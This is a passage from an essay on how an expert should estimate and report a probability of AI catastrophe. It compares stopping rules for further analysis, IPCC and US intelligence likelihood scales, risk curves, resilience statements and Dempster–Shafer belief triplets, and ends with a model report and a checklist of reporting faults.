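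Berger and Strawderman (1996), in *Choice of Hierarchical Priors*, agree that the top level usually has less effect than other parts of a model, but add that its effect can be substantial when there are few cases for each top-level quantity. They also show that a common default, treating all top-level values as equally likely, can give estimates that are never better on average than some other method's and are sometimes worse.

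This matters for AI catastrophe because there are no past cases. According to the theorem, we can learn little about the higher levels from data, so data won't correct a bad choice there. A third level is safe to ignore if the plausible choices for it lead to nearly the same distribution over the risk. Our expert has to check this by trying a few of those choices, since she can't count on evidence to make the choice harmless.

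### The cost of thinking

Extra levels take up our expert's time. Leonard Savage, who had doubted that higher levels were useful, raised a related puzzle in 1967. Suppose someone must bet on a remote digit of π. Under Savage's own theory, she must act on everything that follows logically from what she knows, including the digit. So she would have to compute it, even if that cost more than the prize. If the prize for naming the digit is $1, a guess is worth 10 cents, so computing the digit can add at most 90 cents. The philosopher Ian Hacking considered the problem "entirely general".

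Doubts about an argument are often of this kind. Our expert may already know enough to find the flaw in her case for 5%, but not have had time to look for it. In the company's decision, settling the supplier's share is worth $300,000. A week of thought with a 2% chance of settling it is therefore worth $6,000, but if she has no realistic way of settling it, the week is worth nothing.

But she may not know that the chance is 2%. She could spend time estimating it, and also time deciding how long to spend on the estimate. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, analyses this regress with a choice between $100 and a prize that is worth $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. A person offered this choice can treat the answer as unknown, even though one of the two possibilities is logically impossible. She can also try to compute the answer, or buy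 a book of algorithms. She may be unsure how well each would work, and want a way to choose between them.

Lipman models a person's doubts by adding options for resolving each one, then doubts about each new option, until another round would add nothing new. He proves that such a point always exists, although reaching it can take more steps than an ordinary infinite sequence contains. The options then include every way of thinking further, and the person picks whichever looks best to her. She doesn't have to work through the steps herself, because they are only an economist's way of describing her situation.

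The proof shows that our expert can stop thinking without contradiction and without first justifying her method of stopping, but it doesn't establish how long she should think. She can treat "decide now" and "think for another week" as options in the same decision and compare them using the beliefs she has today.

### A rule for stopping

When a decision has a known threshold, a decision-maker can judge whether to add another level of doubt by asking what she could learn about it before she has to choose, and what her credence would be after each possible answer. If no answer would change her choice, she should stop. If some would, she should multiply the probability of each such answer by the loss that changing her choice would avoid, then add the results. She should continue only if the total outweighs the expense, effort and delay of finding out.

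Under the rule, in the company's decision, she should check the system for the fault if this costs less than $1.5 million. If she can't check the system, she should look into the supplier's share, provided that costs less than $0.3 million. She should not ask about the training method at all. If the company will choose again later, she should apply the rule to the later choices too, and keep her whole distribution until the last one is made.

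The rule fails when two doubts matter only in combination. Suppose again that the precaution has an even chance of working, independently of the fault. Learning only about the fault is worth nothing, since the precaution now pays only above 12%. Learning only whether the precaution works is also worth nothing, because even a perfect one isn't worth buying at 5%. Under the rule, she would stop both times. But there is a one-in-four chance that the system has the fault and the precaution works. If she learned that both were true, the company would pay $6 million to avoid an expected loss of $9 million. Learning both facts is therefore worth a quarter of the $3 million difference, or $750,000.

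She can fix the rule by applying it to groups of doubts as well as to single doubts. Ten doubts form 45 pairs and more than a thousand groups, so she can't check every one. She should start with facts that must all be true for the precaution to be worthwhile. For many AI policies, the danger must be high and the policy must reduce it. If one team studies only the danger and another studies only the policy, each could correctly conclude that its own work wouldn't change the decision, even though the two findings together might.

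The rule also depends on which possible answers she lists. Suppose the precaution works but costs $10 million. With only 1% and 9% on her list, nothing she could learn would justify buying it, so she would stop. Now suppose she should also have given 5% weight to a worse fault with a 40% risk. Her credence would then be about 6.8%, still too low to justify buying the precaution. But finding out whether the system has that fault would be worth $1.5 million, as much as the original check. Before she stops, she should ask someone who disagrees with her whether the risk could be above 10%, and what would make it that high.

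## Reporting the estimate and the doubt about it

Our expert has an estimate of 5% and reasons to think that it could be 1% or 9%. Other people will have to act on her estimate without having followed her reasoning. Some will compare it with a threshold, as the company did with its 6%. Others will need to decide whether to wait for more evidence, or will want to replace one of her assumptions with their own. Most standard ways of reporting a risk support only some of these uses.

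### A scale for likelihood and a scale for confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses two scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, "very unlikely" means 0% to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0% to 1%. The confidence scale rates evidence and agreement, as in the warming estimate that Hill quotes, and runs from "very low" to "very high". A confidence level is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80%.

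An IPCC author should normally give a probability only if confidence in it is high or very high, and then doesn't have to state the confidence. In practice, authors also give probabilities with medium confidence, as they did in the warming estimate. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the author should write only "limited evidence, low agreement", with no probability or confidence level. An estimate of AI catastrophe would almost certainly get this label, which would be accurate but impossible to compare with a threshold of 6%.

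*Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets similar rules for American intelligence analysts. It defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, so a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. Our expert's 5% falls on the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", and the scale has no term for anything below 1%. An analyst's confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

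ODNI made that last rule after senior readers complained that the combination was confusing. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper that dates from 2019, found that the confusion had continued. One reason is that much the same things determine both the probability and the confidence. In the paper's example, an analyst says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but with low confidence, which makes no sense. An estimate near certainty leaves little room for doubt, since someone at 97% can consistently give at most a 6% chance that her estimate will ever fall to 50%. An estimate of 5% leaves more room, since she can consistently give a one-in-four chance that it will reach 20%.

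Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked experts contributing to IPCC reports what range of probabilities they understood by phrases such as "very unlikely" with "medium confidence". The experts gave wider ranges, with both ends closer to 50%, when the confidence was medium rather than high. Only 20% of their ranges for "very unlikely" with medium confidence fell within the official 0% to 10%, compared with 42% with high confidence. For "likely", the shares were 18% and 50%. Only 12% of the experts declined to assign a confidence level to a finding with low evidence and low agreement, although the guidance tells authors not to assign one.

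Moving an estimate towards 50% can be reasonable, as in Alexander's election example, but a reader who does so counts the doubt twice if the author has already allowed for mistakes in the analysis. One reader might take "5%, low confidence" to mean 10% or 15%, while another might take it as a reason to ignore the warning. The survey covered authors, who should know the scales best, so policymakers may well understand them less.

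Kause and colleagues suggest printing the numbers next to the words. Their own paper shows why this would help, since at one point it mistakenly gives "very likely" as 66–100%, which is the range for "likely".

### From a worst case to a family of curves

Risk engineers have a longer scale, with six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty, which Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished in 1996. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend aiming for the higher levels when the stakes in AI are high. The examples below use made-up numbers.

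| Level | What the analyst reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | People could lose control of an AI system |
| 1 | The worst case | Everyone could die |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound for the people most exposed | A failure of an AI-run power grid could endanger all 2 million people who depend on it |
| 3 | A single best estimate | A 5% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity |
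| 4 | One risk curve, giving the chance of at least a certain amount of harm | 25% for at least 1,000 deaths, 11% for at least a million, 5% for over a tenth of humanity |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | 10%, 2% and 1% if alignment is easy; 40%, 20% and 9% if it is hard |

At level 3, the best estimate can be a mean, a median or a mode, and the analyst should say which. In Froolow's simulation the mean was more than three times the median.

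The level 4 figures are equally weighted averages of the two level 5 curves. Unlike those averages, the curves show how much of the 5% comes from not knowing whether alignment is hard, provided that the analyst also publishes the weights. Touzet and colleagues note that the distance between curves can also represent disagreement between experts, so the analyst needs to say what each curve stands for.

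The scale doesn't need a sixth level for doubt about the weights, because a reader who thinks alignment is 70% likely to be hard can apply that weight to the same curves and get 6.6% for the largest harm. A reader who is making only one decision about one event, and accepts the expert's weights, needs only the mean at level 3. The full family of curves takes more work, and more of its numbers are guesses. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that people tend to rely too much on numbers, especially when they look precise.

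### One number and its resilience

People often round an estimate to show that they are unsure of it. Lewis (2020) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that this loses information. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 should say 0.37, rather than "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely", and add how far she expects the figure to move.

Rounding does the most damage when other people calculate with the result. Rounding Carlsmith's six probabilities to the nearest 10% gives 70%, 80%, 40%, 70%, 40% and 100%. Their product is 6.3% instead of 5.1%, which would put the estimate above a 6% threshold.

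One of Lewis's examples is a forecaster who says 37% but expects that an hour's thought would move the estimate up or down by a factor of two. If she thought doubling and halving were equally likely, she should already be saying about 46%, the average of 74% and 18.5%. To stay at 37%, she has to give doubling a one-in-three chance. Anyone who describes resilience as a factor should check the weights, because equal factors up and down always need unequal ones.

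A resilience statement also has to specify what would change the estimate and by how much, which the label "low confidence" leaves out. An hour's thought might move our expert from 5% to 4.5% or 5.5%, while learning how hard alignment is would move her to 1% or 9%. A reader who would act only on an estimate above 6% has no reason to pay for the hour of thought, but may have good reason to pay for research on alignment.

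AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* summarises research in which stating uncertainty numerically made people less confident in the figure, as it should, but did not make them trust its source less. This is a reason to state the doubts that some people leave out for fear of losing the public's trust, though people may react differently to a forecast of human extinction than to an ordinary statistic.

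### Certainty for, certainty against, and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes replacing the single number with three. Using Dempster–Shafer theory, an expert divides a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

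Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. The triplet [C, N, I] is therefore [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The Belief in a star is C, or 17%, because you know of one star among six faces. The Plausibility of a star is C + I, or 67%, because four faces could have one. For the probability, Lohn uses

*p* = C / (C + N),

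which here is one third, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

Two experts who both say 25% can mean very different things. One might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0]. She thinks she knows all there is to know, so her Belief and Plausibility are both 25%, and more research would not change her estimate. The other might have [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. He has almost no evidence either way, so his Belief is 0.1% and his Plausibility is 99.7%, and more research might move his estimate almost anywhere.

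Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project could have had the same Belief. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, although the evidence for catastrophe is equally weak in both. The groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but thinks the groups' actual arguments suggest their Beliefs differed too.

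The weak point is converting a triplet to a probability. The second expert's 25% depends on only 0.4% of the total, because the formula leaves out his ignorance. If he divided his ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, his probability would be 49.9%. A footnote in the brief describes ignorance as effectively a 50% prior, but that approach would give 42% for the die, not one third. The formula also fails when there is no evidence against a catastrophe. In Lohn's example of an expert with the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75], it gives a probability of 100%. So anyone who has to bet must still decide how to treat the ignorance, and the triplet doesn't help with that.

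### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another 20%, and each is certain of no catastrophe for the remainder. Lohn combines their triplets by multiplying every part of one by every part of the other. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other two products pair one expert's catastrophe with the other's safety:

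0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

Lohn calls this 0.29 the conflict. Dempster's rule removes it and divides the other weights by 0.71 so that they add up to 1 again. Yager's rule leaves the other weights as they are and counts the conflict as ignorance.

| | Catastrophe (Belief) | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Second expert | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
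| Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The gap between 0.042 and 0.03 comes entirely from dividing by 0.71. The two rules differ much more on Plausibility, which is 4.2% under Dempster's rule and 32% under Yager's.

Both rules give a Belief well below either expert's figure, because they treat the experts as independent sources who each provide evidence against a catastrophe. Dempster's rule gives the same result as multiplying the experts' odds, which is correct only if both started at 50% and then saw separate evidence.

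The "conflict" isn't a good measure of disagreement either. If both experts said 15%, they would agree completely, but the conflict would still be 0.255, and Yager's rule would treat it as ignorance.

The choice of rule matters less than what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they mean ignorance, there is no conflict, and both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. In an intermediate case, Lohn has an analyst treat each expert as only 30% reliable. The conflict then falls to 0.026, and the two rules give Beliefs of 0.078 and 0.076. But the analyst has to choose the 30%, and nobody can check that estimate either. When experts have read the same articles, Lohn instead recommends a version of the logarithmic pool, which keeps the combined Belief between the experts' individual Beliefs.

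Lohn concedes that having several rules with different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. Suppose one adviser is 99% certain that the first AI disaster will be a cyberattack, another is 99% certain that it will be an engineered disease, and each gives the remaining 1% to a power failure. Dempster's rule makes a power failure 100% certain because it is the only cause both advisers consider possible. Yager's rule gives it 0.01% and counts nearly everything else as ignorance.

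Lohn also accepts that experts using Belief and Plausibility would still be putting numbers on something unknowable, and that they have had less practice with these measures than with probability. There have been too few catastrophes to show which approach is more accurate. Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk better, and allows that probability may turn out to be the best tool.

Lohn cites a 1990 paper by Judea Pearl, which warned that Belief and Plausibility aren't always the lowest and highest values a probability could have, though people are tempted to treat them that way. In the example above, someone who thinks one of the two experts is right, but doesn't know which, should say something between 15% and 20%, yet Dempster's rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at 4.2%. Pearl still credited the approach with "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", and describing evidence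 seems the best use for it. A policymaker can learn a lot by asking about the evidence on each side, without putting the answers through either rule.

### A model report

The table compares how our expert could report her view in each format, and what a reader could do with it.

| Format | What she would write | Can a reader with a 6% threshold decide? | Can the reader judge whether to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
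| IPCC | Limited evidence, low agreement | No | No |
| US intelligence | Very unlikely (5–20%). Low confidence, because… | No, the band includes 6% | No |
| Single number | 5% | Yes | No |
| Triplet | [0.01, 0.19, 0.80] | Only after deciding how to treat the ignorance | Only roughly |
| Number with resilience | 5%, or 1% or 9% after learning how hard alignment is | Yes | Yes |
| Family of curves with weights | The same for several sizes of harm | Yes | Yes |

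Another possible template is the AI Risk Report Card, which Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, propose but have not yet tested on readers. It has six fields: the activity, its consequence, how severe that is, how much it varies, how strong the underlying knowledge is, and an overall risk level. Their example is a language model that screens job applications. It combines "moderate harm" and "high uncertainty" into "very high risk", so a reader who sees only the overall level can't tell how much of it comes from doubt. Our expert should keep the two apart. A report from her might read:

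> **5 December 2026.** I estimate a 5% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by the end of 2100, assuming no major change in regulation. This is a mean, for use in a single decision. I would say 1% if I learned that alignment is easy and 9% if I learned that it is hard. I think these are equally likely, and I don't expect to find out which is true before 2030. The 5% includes a 20% chance that my main argument is wrong. I would say 13% if I knew it was wrong and 3% if I knew it was right. I used a six-step model. I had already read the main surveys, so my estimate is not independent of them. I have not raised the estimate to be cautious.

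For a decision about a particular policy, she should add a second estimate that assumes the policy is in force. If several people write the report together, each should write down an estimate before they discuss it. Mastrandrea and colleagues give this advice because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

Before she publishes the report, she should check it for these faults:

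- **The numbers don't add up.** Each set of conditional figures, multiplied by their weights, should give the main estimate. Here 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% and 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 13% both give 5%.
- **The range has no stated meaning.** "1% to 20%" could be a credal set, the spread of answers in a survey, or the figures she might reach after more research.
- **The range mixes different events.** Wilson and colleagues give a 20% to 57% chance of harm from the screening model, but much of that range comes from using two definitions of harm. She should report a separate probability for each definition.
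- **The report counts a doubt twice.** If the 5% already allows for a flawed argument, a "low confidence" label invites readers to correct for it again.
- **The estimate is the wrong kind of average.** A median or a geometric mean of odds can be far below the mean that a reader needs for a bet.
- **The figure forecasts opinions instead of events.** The LEAP panel's 23% for rapid progress was a forecast of this kind.
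- **The probability includes a safety margin.** Readers who add their own margin will then be more cautious than they intended.
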